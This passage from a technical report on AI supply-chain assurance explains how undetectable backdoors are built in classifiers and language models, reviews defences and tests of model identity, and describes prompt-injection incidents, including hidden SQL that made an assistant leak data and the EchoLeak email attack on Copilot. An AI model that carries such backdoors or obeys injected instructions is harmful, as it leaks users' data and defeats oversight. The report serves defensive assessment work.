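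Open-weight models commonly have eight billion weights, about 65 times as many as GPT-2. Even if the tools could handle a model that large, certifying that one token stays stable under tiny shifts would be of little use to the bank, because adding a secret phrase to a prompt is a much larger change than these certificates cover.

### Why "never writes insecure code" is hard to state

To prove that a model never writes insecure code, someone would have to define the permitted inputs and the acceptable outputs precisely enough for a tool to use.

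The inputs would be all the requests a programmer might send, along with any files the model reads. Existing tools mostly work with ranges of numbers, and text has no good equivalent because changing one word can reverse a request's meaning and rewriting the whole request can preserve it. Defining the input set as every possible sequence of tokens would avoid this problem, but the set would include requests for deliberately insecure code, such as exercises for security students.

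Defining the outputs is harder still. Whether code is secure often depends on its purpose, since a command that deletes files may be correct in one program and a serious flaw in another. An assessor could choose a narrower definition, such as "the checker CodeQL reports no weakness", but the verification tool would then have to analyse the model and the checker together. The competition has a small precedent in a power-grid problem, where the calculation of rule violations was built into the network because the format for stating properties couldn't express it. Doing the same with a code checker would be far more difficult, because a checker is a large conventional program.

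A language model also generates one token at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. A program of 500 tokens takes 500 runs of the network, and any looseness in the bounds for one run carries over into the next. The competition's new format can express properties that involve several runs of a network, but proving them may still be infeasible.

*From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) proposes relating language models to simpler mathematical machines that theorists understand better. It treats formal guarantees for large models as still needed. Meanwhile, a developer can try to prove properties of code that a model has written, such as that a program never writes outside its own memory. This doesn't require understanding the model, but the developer has to repeat the work for each program.

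### Backdoors that no efficient detector can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company wants to sell customers a way to get any application approved by changing a few details. The paper gives one backdoor construction for black-box access and another for white-box access.

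#### The black-box construction

The version for black-box access uses a digital signature, the same tool that publishers use to sign model files:

1. The company creates a private key and a matching public key.
2. It adds a signature checker, which contains the public key, to the classifier. The checker treats one part of each application as a message and another part as a possible signature.
3. If the signature is valid, the checker overrides the classifier's answer. Otherwise the classifier works normally.
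4. To get an application approved, the company signs it with the private key and hides the signature in details that nobody will notice, such as the last digits of the requested amount.

Nobody without the private key can feasibly produce a valid signature, so the bank will never find one by testing. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, which are functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Most modern cryptography depends on the same assumption. The construction works for any classifier. Someone who sees several doctored applications still can't produce a new one.

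With access to the weights, the bank might notice the signature checker, which the paper's construction is not designed to hide. The bank still couldn't find an input that activates the backdoor, because that would require forging a signature.

#### The white-box construction

*Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* describes white-box undetectability as the strictly stronger guarantee, because a detector with the weights can also run every black-box test. The 2022 paper achieves it for a simple kind of network that computes

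*h*(*x*) = sign of Σ *w*ᵢ cos(2π(*g*ᵢ · *x* + *b*ᵢ))

Normally, the trainer draws the numbers in each *g*ᵢ at random and learns only the weights *w*ᵢ from the data. The attacker instead draws the *g*ᵢ from a distribution that looks random but contains a secret direction. Adding a key based on this direction to any input shifts every cosine by about half a cycle. This reverses the sign of every term, so the classifier's answer flips.

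Detecting the secret direction is at least as hard as solving certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers use the same problems to design encryption that should withstand quantum computers. If these problems are as hard as cryptographers believe, no efficient program can distinguish the tampered network from an untampered one, even with all the weights and the training data. A similar construction for another simple type of network relies on the difficulty of sparse PCA, the problem of finding a faint pattern that involves only a few of many variables.

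The attacker changes only the random numbers, so evidence that the developer used the right code and data would not expose the backdoor. The evidence would also have to show that the random numbers were genuine.

This construction has two weaknesses. Anyone who sees an application before and after the change can subtract one from the other to get the key. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) also reports that people without the key can efficiently find changes to the input that work even better than the key. The lattice-based backdoor, though well hidden, therefore gives its owner no exclusive power.

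### Extensions to larger networks and language models

In *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, Kalavasis, Sotiraki and Karbasi (2024) extended white-box undetectability to a much wider range of networks. They assume the developer obfuscates the model before releasing it, for example to protect trade secrets. Their type of obfuscation scrambles a program so that nobody can efficiently tell which of two equivalent programs it came from. For language models, they also use steganography, which hides a message in ordinary-looking text.

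This result is the closest to the bank's problem, but it is far from practical. Bogdanov and colleagues note that such obfuscation is extremely inefficient, and that even the honest models in this scheme have to contain obfuscated programs. Popular open-weight models don't contain such programs.

*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) describes backdoors planted in ordinary pretrained image classifiers, including transformers, by adding a faint signal to a few parts of the final layers and covering it with random noise. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, the trigger worked 93.5 to 99.6% of the time, depending on the network. Across all the experiments, three existing detectors did little better than guessing, with an average advantage of 0.12, where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

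The proof by Choudhary and colleagues compares the backdoored classifier with a clean copy that has similar noise added, so it doesn't show that the backdoored classifier looks like the original. Somebody with the original weights could easily see that they had changed. A platform might refuse models with unexplained noise, although it would then reject some harmless ones. The attack also reduced accuracy on normal images by 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points, and a careful buyer could notice a drop at the upper end of that range.

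Bogdanov and colleagues prove a stronger form of undetectability, in which the tampered and honest weights follow almost the same probability distribution. Even a detector with unlimited computing power could hardly tell them apart. Their theorem covers deep networks, but the first layer must compress the input using fixed random numbers, and the later layers must not stretch or shrink distances too much. Language models normally learn their first layer, so they don't meet these conditions. The backdoor lets the attacker change an input greatly while the output hardly changes. This could help someone pass off one image as a match for another, but it isn't a way to make a model write malicious code.

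*Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) describes a backdoor attack on modern image classifiers. According to Bogdanov and colleagues, the evidence that the backdoor survives several defences comes from experiments, not a proof.

### What the theorems imply about real attacks

If the cryptographic assumptions hold, no efficient detector can catch every backdoor, so an assessor should distrust any product that claims to. The limit applies directly to closed models, because the signature construction works for any classifier and no feasible number of queries would reveal the backdoor.

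The theorems concern backdoors designed to be undetectable, often in a special type of network, so they don't show that the backdoors attackers actually plant are undetectable. Microsoft's scanner found 36 of 41 backdoors that make a model repeat a fixed response, which is consistent with the theorems. The proofs also describe how detection gets harder as networks grow, but they don't guarantee that a backdoor in a network of a particular size will go undetected.

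Whether an attacker can plant an undetectable backdoor also depends on what they control. Somebody who can only post poisoned documents on the web cannot control the random numbers or the final weights. The 2022 paper suggests that backdoors planted by poisoning would probably be detectable, because existing statistical methods can find traces of them. The intruder in the bank's example controls the training run and has more options, but to plant an undetectable backdoor would still need a practical white-box construction for language models, which none of the white-box results described here provides. However, a backdoor that evades existing detectors may be enough for the intruder.

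The theorems also limit verification. If small changes to the input can activate a network's backdoor, no correct tool can prove that the network's answers are stable under such changes. A fast tool that could prove this for clean networks of the same type would distinguish them from backdoored ones, which the white-box theorem rules out. A fast tool must therefore nearly always fail on that type of network, even when the network is clean. On other networks a tool may succeed, and its proof then excludes any trigger within the range of changes it covers.

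### Defending a model without detecting the backdoor

An operator may be able to block a backdoor's effect without knowing whether the model has one, but fine-tuning is not guaranteed to do this. The 2022 paper proves that an attacker can convert any network into a slightly larger one that gives the same answers but that gradient descent, the usual training method, cannot change. Fine-tuning would then fail as a defence, although the operator would probably notice that it had no effect.

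#### Smoothing and random queries

Randomised smoothing can provide a guarantee because it works no matter how the attacker built the model. The 2022 paper proves that it neutralises any backdoor whose trigger changes the input by much less than the noise does. The operator therefore needs to know roughly how large the trigger is. An attacker who knows the noise level can choose a larger trigger, and adding more noise eventually makes the model useless. The method also requires similar inputs to usually have similar correct answers. This is reasonable for photographs, but in text the word "not" can reverse the correct answer, and the bank has no limit on how much text a trigger might add.

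*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) presents defences that use the structure of the task. They work out the answer to one question from the answers to other, randomly chosen questions. As a simple illustration, suppose a model should multiply a number by 7 and give the last two digits. For 12 the correct answer is 84, but a backdoor makes the model answer 0. The operator picks a random number, say 45, and asks about 45 and about 12 + 45 = 57. The model answers 15 and 99, so the operator gets the correct answer, 99 − 15 = 84, without asking about 12. If the operator picks from 0 to 99 and wraps sums around at 100, the chance of hitting the trigger by accident is 2%.

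This defence needs no access to the weights, so a customer could use it even with a closed model. But it works only if the correct answers follow a suitable mathematical rule. The 2024 results cover functions that are close to linear or polynomial, and functions dominated by a few simple wave-like patterns. The general use of a language model doesn't meet this condition, because nobody knows a rule that would turn a model's answers about random texts into the correct answer to a legal question or a secure piece of code.

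#### When a defender can recognise a trigger

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, asked when a defender can recognise a trigger as it arrives. This is easier than searching a model in advance, because the defender has a particular input to examine. They define the problem as a game about functions that answer 0 or 1:

1. The attacker chooses a clean function and a distribution of ordinary inputs.
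2. Chance picks a trigger from that distribution.
3. The attacker creates a backdoored function that gives a different answer on the trigger, but disagrees with the clean one on at most a share ε of ordinary inputs.
4. The defender receives either the clean function with an ordinary input or the backdoored function with the trigger, and has to say which.

The random choice of trigger is essential. If two functions differ on a single input and the attacker can choose that input freely, the defender may have no way to tell which function is the original.

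With unlimited computing power, the defender can win almost every time if ε is much smaller than 1/*d*. Here *d* is the VC dimension, which measures how flexible the available functions are by the largest number of inputs they can label in every possible combination. The defender learns a replacement from a random sample of the suspect function's own answers, then checks whether the two functions agree on the new input. The sample probably contains none of the altered answers, so the replacement is unlikely to inherit the backdoor. Repeating this with fresh samples and taking a majority vote makes the result more reliable.

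For a sample of *m* inputs, the replacement's error rate is at most about *d*/*m*. If *d* is 1,000, a sample of 100,000 keeps the error rate to about 1%. If the backdoor alters two answers in a million, such a sample has about an 18% chance of including an altered answer, which is low enough for the vote to work.

Large language models don't satisfy the conditions for this defence. A real attacker can choose the trigger. The VC dimension of common neural networks can exceed their number of weights, so an error rate of 1% for a model with eight billion weights could require at least 800 billion examples for each replacement. The general method also takes exponential time. Christiano and colleagues show that an efficient version exists whenever the functions are efficiently learnable in a strict mathematical sense, but nobody has shown that large language models meet this condition. They also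 prove, under cryptographic assumptions, that no efficient defence works for classes of functions rich enough to contain obfuscated programs.

Some simpler models allow a much faster defence. A decision tree reaches its answer through a series of yes-or-no questions about the input. If an input reaches its answer only after 40 questions, about one random input in 2^40 would take the same path. The defender can treat such an input as suspicious without training a replacement. Christiano and colleagues hope to find similar defences for other models by examining how a model reaches an answer. One obvious version, which would flag rare patterns in the intermediate steps of a logical formula, can fail because an attacker can rewrite a backdoored formula so that every individual step looks common.

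They also suggest giving the defender more information about how the model was made. In their obfuscated example, anyone with the secret key used to build the function could easily find the trigger. A developer investigating its own training cluster might recover something equally useful, but a bank that has only downloaded the weights could not.

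## Checking models served by others and models built into larger systems

Scans, tests and proofs apply to a model as it was when someone examined it. Before customers use the model, an operator or provider may round its weights, train it further, give it new instructions or connect it to a database. Customers of a closed model may never learn of these changes. An assessor therefore has to check whether the running model is the one that passed the tests, and how much damage it could do as part of a larger system.

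### What can change after a test

Rounding a model's weights may change its answers. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) compared five open-weight models with copies whose weights they had rounded to eight bits. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, no score changed by more than half a percentage point. Some other scores changed more, with Llama-3-8B's falling from 20.4% to 15.2% on a mathematics test and Llama-3-70B's rising from 29.6% to 33.2% on difficult science questions. The researchers ran these two tests only four times, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

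Accuracy scores don't measure whether a rounded model still refuses dangerous requests or resists hidden instructions. In the merging experiment described earlier, a model's refusals fell sharply while its accuracy barely changed. Rounding is a different kind of change and may do much less harm, but the operator has to test for that harm separately.

An attacker could also exploit rounding. If a computer rounds weights to one decimal place, 0.28 and 0.32 both become 0.3. An attacker could plant a backdoor in the rounded model, then adjust the unrounded weights until the unrounded model behaves normally, making sure each weight still rounds to the same value. Somebody who scanned and tested only the unrounded model would miss the backdoor, which would appear when the operator rounded the weights.

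A provider can change a model's behaviour by editing the system prompt, which contains the operator's standing instructions. This leaves the weights unchanged, so a hash of the weights can't reveal it. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) mentions three incidents in 2025 in which users of the social network X received a version of the chatbot Grok with an altered system prompt. Grok's developer, xAI, blamed two of these on rogue employees and one on a bad update.

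### Testing which model a provider serves

Customers usually reach a closed model through an API, an interface that lets their software send requests and receive answers, so they can't hash or scan the model itself. A dishonest provider could save money by answering with a cheaper model, and few customers would notice.

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, identified 17 resellers that offer indirect access to models such as GPT-5 and Gemini, including in countries where the developers don't sell them. They tested eight models from each of three resellers with LLMmap, a tool that compares a model's answers to certain questions with a database of known models' answers and finds the closest match. In 11 of the 24 cases, the closest match was not the model the reseller claimed to offer. Two resellers' versions of GPT-5 most resembled GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight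 model. Zhang and colleagues treat such matches as evidence, but not proof, of substitution.

A correct match doesn't guarantee the same behaviour either. All three resellers' versions of Gemini-2.5-flash matched the right model, but they answered only about 37% of medical exam questions correctly, compared with 84% for Google's official service. The study doesn't establish why. One jailbreak also scored 0.90 through the official service but only about 0.67 through the resellers, on a scale where higher scores mean more harmful answers. Somebody who tested the model's safety through a reseller would have underestimated the risk of the official version.

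Substitution is harder to detect if the provider swaps only some of the answers. Cai and colleagues studied this using model equality testing, which checks whether two sets of answers could plausibly come from the same model. When a fifth of the answers came from a rounded copy of the model, the test flagged a substitution only about 5% of the time, which is as often as it would wrongly flag an honest provider.

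#### Allowing for honest differences

Honest providers also run the same model with different settings. One may allow more randomness in the choice of words, while another discourages repetition. A test that ignores these differences may accuse honest providers. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, describe a method designed to tolerate them:

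1. The customer sends 200 ordinary requests and runs the answers through their own copy of the claimed model.
2. For each answer, they calculate how surprising the words are according to the copy, and convert this into a score: *z* = (surprise − expected surprise) / standard deviation.
3. They adjust the copy's temperature, the setting that controls randomness, until the scores add up to as close to zero as possible. This removes most differences that affect all the answers alike.
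4. They count the answers with a score above 3 and raise an alarm if there are more than a set limit. The limit comes from running the same procedure on genuine answers produced with many different settings.

For example, if an answer has an expected surprise of 40, a standard deviation of 5 and an actual surprise of 60, its score is 4 and it counts as suspicious. In the main experiments, the limit was between 5 and 8 suspicious answers. If a provider used the wrong model for a tenth of 200 answers, or about 20, fewer than half of those would have to count as suspicious to exceed the limit.

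The table compares the error rates of the three methods. The first two rows come from Zhang and colleagues' tests of services they set up themselves, where the wrong model gave every answer. In the third row, the wrong model gave only a tenth of the answers.

| Method | What the customer needs | False alarms | Missed substitutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMmap | Database of known models' answers | 3% | 5% |
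| Model equality testing | Answers from the genuine model | 4.7% | 18.7% |
| API-TAIL | The claimed model's weights | At most 6.9% for any of 26 services | At most 31% in 13 of 16 settings, 58 to 100% in the other three |

API-TAIL's miss rate depends on how much the substitute resembles the claimed model. The method almost always detected DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash in place of Qwen3.8-27B. It almost never detected the previous Qwen release in long answers from the developer's own platform. It also raised almost no alarms on short answers from providers that had rounded the weights to four bits. A pass is therefore weak evidence that the provider serves the weights in their original precision. One audit cost less than $0.16 in API charges and took two to eight minutes on a graphics processor.

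*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) reported good results for another method, including against a copy of a Gemma model rounded to four bits. When Mei and colleagues adjusted that method to tolerate legitimate differences in settings, it detected almost none of the cases with 10% substitution in their main short-answer tests. They were comparing a rival method with their own, but the result suggests that tests calibrated on a single configuration may work less well in practice than they appear to.

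Methods that need the weights can't test a closed model. A reseller's customer can compare the reseller's answers with those from the developer's official service, as Zhang and colleagues did. A customer who already uses the official service can compare its answers only with earlier ones from the same service.

### Detecting silent updates

Comparing a service with its own past can show that something has changed. Chauvin and colleagues do this with log probabilities, numbers some providers return to show how likely the model considered each possible next token. Their program sends the single letter "x", asks for one token in reply and repeats this several times. It averages each token's log probability, then compares the averages from two periods:

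change = (1/*n*) Σ |*a*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ|

Here *a*ᵢ and *b*ᵢ are the averages for token *i* in the two periods, and *n* is the number of tokens. The numbers fluctuate slightly even if nobody changes the model, so the program reports a change only when the difference is much larger than usual.

In tests on altered copies of five small models, the method could detect changes as small as a single step of ordinary fine-tuning. Changes made with LoRA, a common way to train adapters, were harder to detect because they moved the weights much less. Hourly checks would cost about $0.14 a year per service at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $146 for model equality testing.

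Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 189 services from ten providers for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes, or roughly 0.9 per service per year, and 34 of these affected open-weight models. They found none in a combined 6.9 years of monitoring 19 OpenAI services. This is compatible with up to about 0.4 detectable changes per service per year, by the same reasoning as for tests without a failure.

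No provider confirmed a particular change. Nebius and Lambda declined to give details, although Nebius said it makes changes regularly. The method can't distinguish a new model from an update to the provider's hardware or software, so an alarm only gives the customer a reason to investigate.

The method requires log probabilities, and only 23% of the services that the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a large API marketplace, returned them. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes an alternative that examines only the first token of an answer and needs no privileged access. A provider could also evade detection by recognising the test request and answering it with the old model.

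Short substitutions are likely to go undetected as well, because the monitoring programme compared blocks of 24 hourly samples. If a provider switched models for one hour, only one sample in a block would differ, and the average would shift by 1/24 of the actual change, probably too little to trigger an alarm.

### Answers signed by hardware

Trusted hardware, described earlier as a way to check training, can also sign a statement identifying the model that is answering. The customer's program checks the hashes in this statement before sending any data. The customer's connection must end inside the protected machine, because otherwise the provider could show a valid statement from one server and answer from another.

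Cai and colleagues measured how much this protection slows a model by running Llama-3-8B on one NVIDIA H100 processor with and without it. With 64 requests at once, the protected server produced 2.88% fewer tokens per second and took 16% longer to produce the first token. With a single request, it produced 15.38% fewer tokens per second and took 9% longer to produce the first. Commercial providers normally handle many requests at once, so their loss in tokens per second is probably closer to 2.88%, but it might be larger for a large model spread over many processors.

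Unlike the statistical tests, this check has practically no false alarms or misses caused by chance, because changing a single weight changes the hash. It also detects rounding and partial substitution, but the customer has to trust the hardware, as with training.

The main obstacle is that customers can't add the protection themselves. NVIDIA's Hopper and Blackwell processors support it, but the provider has to turn it on, publish the hashes and let others inspect the software that runs the model. Cai and colleagues tested their own server, so their results show that the method is practical for a small model but don't show that commercial providers offer it.

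For a closed model, a matching hash shows only that the weights are the same as before. The customer can tell whether they are safe only if someone trustworthy has examined the weights that produce that hash.

Cryptographic proofs are an alternative, but they are still slow for this purpose too. Chauvin and colleagues cite zkLLM, a system that takes several minutes to produce a proof for a model with 13 billion weights.

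### What outside evaluators of closed models can see

A customer can't examine a closed model's weights but may be able to rely on an outside evaluator who has. How much the evaluator sees depends mostly on the developer. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) observes that most outside evaluators can only send inputs and read outputs. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a report from the UK defence think tank RUSI, finds that developers still decide on access case by case. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models requires "sufficient access" for evaluators, but nobody has settled what this means.

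The table combines examples of tests from Tlaie and Farrell with risk ratings from RUSI.

| Access | What an evaluator can do | RUSI's rating for theft of the model | RUSI's rating for tampering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send requests and read answers | Red teaming; tests on unfamiliar kinds of input | Medium | Not applicable |
| Read weights and activations | Look for signs of a backdoor; study how the model reaches its answers | High | Not applicable |
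| Change the weights | Fine-tune the model and compare its safety before and after | Medium | High |

RUSI's ratings are expert judgements, not measured frequencies, and are based on workshops and consultations with 39 experts, including some from AI developers. Google supported the project. Someone who can send enough requests to a model may be able to train a copy of it on its answers, so the rating for requests is not low.

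In February 2023 Meta gave approved researchers the weights of its LLaMA model. Somebody soon leaked them on the file-sharing network BitTorrent, and nobody can reverse such a leak.

But limiting evaluators to sending requests and reading answers also has a serious drawback, because they can't search the weights for a backdoor. In Anthropic's auditing exercise, described earlier, only the team limited to prompts failed.

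A developer can reduce this conflict by letting evaluators run programs that analyse the weights on the developer's machines and return only the results, so that the evaluators can't copy the weights. Tlaie and Farrell call this "de facto white-box" access. Even a small model with eight billion weights takes up about 16 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, so an evaluator who could export only 10 megabytes a day would need more than four years to copy it.

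Hurel and colleagues recommend similar environments that block exports, along with secure hardware, session logs and passwords that expire automatically. These controls reduce the risk of theft much more than they limit the evidence evaluators can gather, so letting evaluators read the weights under these controls seems a better compromise than a complete ban. Evaluators less often need permission to change the weights, and they could do so on an isolated copy that the developer deletes afterwards.

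The customer must still confirm that the evaluator's report covers the model the service is running. Evaluators often examine an unfinished version before release, and the developer may continue training it. Evaluators could record a hash of the weights they examined, and customers could compare it with the hash in a signed statement from the provider's hardware. This would require developers, evaluators and providers to support the same scheme.

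### Testing the application around a model

A model that matches its hash and passes every test can still expose data if the software around it gives it too much access. Peter Garraghan, who runs the AI testing company Mindgard, describes such a case in *Why Testing AI Models in Isolation Misses the Real Security Risk* (SC Magazine UK). His team tested an AI assistant at a large software provider. In ordinary use, the assistant followed its instructions, avoided forbidden subjects and didn't readily reveal sensitive data.

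The testers worked through the assistant's API and used each answer to plan the next attack. Some answers contained company data that looked like database output, so the testers suspected that the assistant could send commands to a database. They hid instructions written in SQL, a database query language, inside normal-looking requests. The assistant then returned company and system data that the user had no right to see.

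Garraghan blames weak access controls and missing input filters. A standard test of the model would have missed the problem, because understanding SQL is harmless until the model can reach a database. Outsiders can't verify the story because he doesn't name the client, and his company sells this kind of testing. Still, each step is plausible, and the underlying mistake is familiar from conventional software.

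Access controls would have been a better defence than a filter. A filter has to recognise hostile text, and the adaptive attacks described earlier defeated most such filters. If the database checked the rights of the person making the request, it would not release other people's data even when the model followed the attacker's instructions. This protection fails if the assistant connects through its own account with broad access, because the database then checks only the assistant's rights.

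The bank from the earlier examples could use the same model to handle customers' emails in several ways. If an email contained a hidden instruction and the model obeyed it, the damage would depend on what the bank had allowed the model to do:

| What the assistant can do | Worst likely result |
|---|---|
| Summarise the email for an employee | A misleading summary |
| Look up the sender's own records and reply | The sender receives data they could already see |
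| Look up any customer's records and reply | The sender receives other customers' data |
| Make payments without approval | The bank loses money |

Documents that the model retrieves can also carry an attack, even if the user is honest. Hurel and colleagues describe EchoLeak, a flaw that researchers at Aim Security Labs found in Microsoft 365 Copilot in early 2025. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions, and when Copilot processed it, Copilot could follow them and leak internal files or messages to an outside server. The attack depended on Copilot being able to read outside text, open private files and send data out. Blocking any one of these abilities would have stopped the attack, even if the model remained just as easy to deceive.

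Attackers can sometimes steal data from an AI system without deceiving the model. Google reported in August 2025 that thieves had stolen access tokens belonging to Drift, an AI chatbot connected to many companies' Salesforce accounts. The tokens worked like passwords and let the thieves take large amounts of customer data. Testing the chatbot's answers would not have revealed this risk, but a review of its tokens and what each one allowed could have shown how much data was exposed.

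An application test should start with an inventory of everything the assistant can read, change or send. A tester can then log in as an ordinary user and try to reach data that belongs to somebody else. Planting a fake record with a unique name in that data makes the result easy to judge, because if the name appears in an answer, the access controls have failed. The tester should also place hostile instructions in every kind of document that outsiders can influence, and check what the assistant does as well as what it writes.

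### When to reassess a system

Repeating every check after every change would be expensive and often unnecessary. An operator needs to repeat only the checks whose evidence the change has made obsolete.

| Change | What to check again |
|---|---|
| Rounded, merged or fine-tuned weights | File identity, backdoor searches and behaviour |
| New system prompt or chat template | The new text, and behaviour with it |
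| New tool, document source or permission | Access controls, and the complete application under attack |
| Model update by the provider, or an unexplained alarm | Behaviour and the complete application |
| Newly published attack | Resistance to that attack, even if the system hasn't changed |

The easiest way for an operator to manage updates is to choose a fixed version of a model, if the provider offers one, and test the next version before switching. The operator still depends on the provider to keep the fixed version unchanged. Zhang and colleagues warn that passing a test during one period doesn't show that a service will give consistent answers later, so the operator also needs to repeat the identity tests.

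Monitoring can catch problems between assessments. The hourly checks described above may reveal a silent update, and records of the assistant's actions may reveal a sudden rise in database queries or a payment to an unfamiliar account. The operator can also require human approval for the most dangerous actions, so that a person can stop them before they do damage.

Monitoring could also help the bank find a backdoor that no test had triggered. If the intruder used the secret phrase and the assistant tried to make an unauthorised payment, the bank's records would contain the attempted payment and the exact text that came before it. Investigators could replay that text on an isolated copy of the model and remove parts of it until they found the trigger. This would work only if the bank kept complete records and recognised the backdoor's behaviour as wrong.

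## What official guidance asks for and how much of it can be shown

Australia's cyber security agency published guidance on AI supply chains in October 2025. In March 2026 it issued a revised version with agencies from Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The Australian Signals Directorate's summary of the changes, *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026), lists the main additions as advice on revising risk management, isolating and testing outside data before use, and testing whether models behave as expected.

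The full text is in *Artificial intelligence and machine learning Supply chain risks and mitigations*, the edition from New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC-NZ). The agencies wrote it for organisations that build or buy AI systems. They attach a key question to nearly every risk, and four of these questions cover the main worries of a bank that has downloaded a model. The agencies don't specify how good an answer has to be. The table pairs each question with the strongest evidence an organisation could in principle obtain.

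| Key question | Strongest available evidence | What remains unshown |
|---|---|---|
| Is a saved model uncompromised? | A signature from the expected publisher that covers every file, a weights-only format and no custom scripts | Whether the files were harmless when the publisher signed them |
| Has anybody maliciously modified the model? | Matching hashes for changes after release; a backdoor search for earlier changes | Whether the model has a backdoor that the search can't detect |
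| Does the model hide malware? | A weights-only format and no custom scripts, so that the package has no code to extract a payload | Whether the weights hold hidden data that other software could extract |
| Has anybody tampered with the training data? | Hashes of every document, a screen for poison, and proof that the developer trained on those documents | Whether somebody poisoned the documents before the developer collected them, in a way the screen missed |

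The bank can, on its own, insist on a safe format, and it needs only a signature from the publisher. The developer would have to supply nearly all the evidence about training data.

### How well the agencies' advice works

The advice on malicious code in saved models is the most reliable. The agencies recommend formats that store only weights, which they say "rarely have significant downsides". This is mostly true for new models, but teams with older models may have to convert them.

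The agencies recommend checksums, hashes and digital signatures to detect tampering. NCSC-NZ and its partners acknowledge that such a check "only verifies integrity against the source", so it doesn't detect changes made before publication, such as the intruder's in the bank example. The passage is about datasets, but they also refer readers to it for models.

They also recommend reproducible builds, in which the developer releases a model's components with instructions, and users assemble the model and confirm the result with a checksum. This can work for steps such as converting a file format. It would usually fail for training, because training rarely produces the same weights twice. Users could still read the code and screen the data.

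Performance testing will miss a backdoor unless the tester happens to use the trigger, but it may well reveal cruder tampering that lowers the model's quality overall or on one subject. The agencies add that comparing a model with a reference dataset is pointless if somebody has tampered with that dataset.

The agencies also suggest training several models on different data and comparing their outputs. This could help detect a backdoor when an attacker uses it, but probably not before, because until then all the models would behave normally. For example, if a bank sent each loan application to three models and only one model approved a particular application, an employee could look into the disagreement. If the bank downloaded the models, it would also have to check that they weren't built from the same parent model, since different publishers can release models with the same parent. The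 agencies say this method may be impractical for lower-risk uses because it is complex and takes more resources. It is also harder to apply to free text, since untampered models often word their answers differently.

Some of the recommendations conflict with each other. The agencies say that pruning (removing some of the weights), compressing or fine-tuning a model can reduce some poisoning and disrupt hidden malware. But these methods don't reliably remove backdoors, and a model changed in any of these ways no longer matches the publisher's signature. An organisation can handle this by verifying the original, then signing and testing its own altered version.

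The agencies also favour models that output explanations of how they reach their decisions, such as reasoning models. A model's written reasoning can help an investigator, but it is weak evidence of integrity because an attacker could train the model to produce reasoning that omits the planted behaviour.

#### Training data

The agencies concede that poisoning is hard to detect, especially if somebody compromised the data at the source. They recommend trusted sources, isolation and automated tests for outside data, and records of every change to a dataset. How much such records help depends on when the attacker acts. SC Media's *AI data security best practices outlined by CISA and partners* covers earlier guidance, from May 2025, in which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the National Security Agency (NSA) and others warned about two attacks on data from the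 web:

- In split-view poisoning, an attacker takes over an expired web domain that a dataset still points to. Developers who download the dataset then get the attacker's text. If the people who compiled the dataset recorded a hash of each page, a developer can detect the swap.
- In frontrunning, an attacker edits a page shortly before somebody copies it. Wikipedia is vulnerable because it publishes snapshots on a predictable schedule, twice a month. The attacker's text may get into the snapshot before another editor removes it. A hash of the snapshot would then match perfectly, because it describes the poisoned text.

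The agencies advise customers to choose models with AIBOMs that list their data sources, but most of the AIBOMs that Erfan and colleagues generated from models' Hugging Face pages named no dataset. A bank that followed this advice strictly would have to reject those models or get the information from the publisher privately.

#### Tools that users have to assess themselves

NCSC-NZ and its partners recommend security tools such as model scanners, but warn that the tools' effectiveness "can be hard to verify". They tell users to assess the tools for themselves before relying on them. Few users could do this for a backdoor scanner, because they would need models with several kinds of planted backdoor to measure how many the scanner misses, and hundreds of clean models to measure how often it raises false alarms. Sharing a test collection among many organisations would cost each of them much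 less, although attackers could practise on a public one.

### Checking provenance before behaviour

In October 2026 Microsoft and NVIDIA published a joint paper for organisations that run open-weight models themselves. According to Help Net Security, the companies sort the risks into 30 types and advise readers to "establish provenance before behavior". In practice, this means checking the model's signature before testing the model. The order is sensible because a test result applies only to the copy that the tester ran. Even thousands of good results would be little evidence about the developer's version if a reseller had altered the tested copy, and they would no longer apply if somebody replaced the file after the tests.

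The rule uses "provenance" narrowly, to mean a model's route from the publisher to the customer and not what happened during training. The bank could follow the rule exactly and still install a model with the intruder's backdoor. But it would know for certain which model it has. If another user later found the backdoor and published the file's hash, the bank could tell at once whether its own copy was affected.

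Microsoft and NVIDIA advise organisations to record the integrity of an unsigned model as an open risk. Such entries would probably be common for now. The record doesn't reduce the risk, but it shows whoever approves the model which check is missing.

NVIDIA has since released tests based on the same list of risks. Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models* reports that the suite, Model Risk Bench, came out on 1 December 2026 and combines risk definitions, tests and further training to correct weaknesses. The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis has built the list into a public safety ranking that tests both harmful and legitimate requests, so that a model can't get a perfect score by refusing everything. Common tests would make it easier for a bank to compare suppliers. But developers can train on public tests, and no ranking can account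 for a trigger its designers don't know about.

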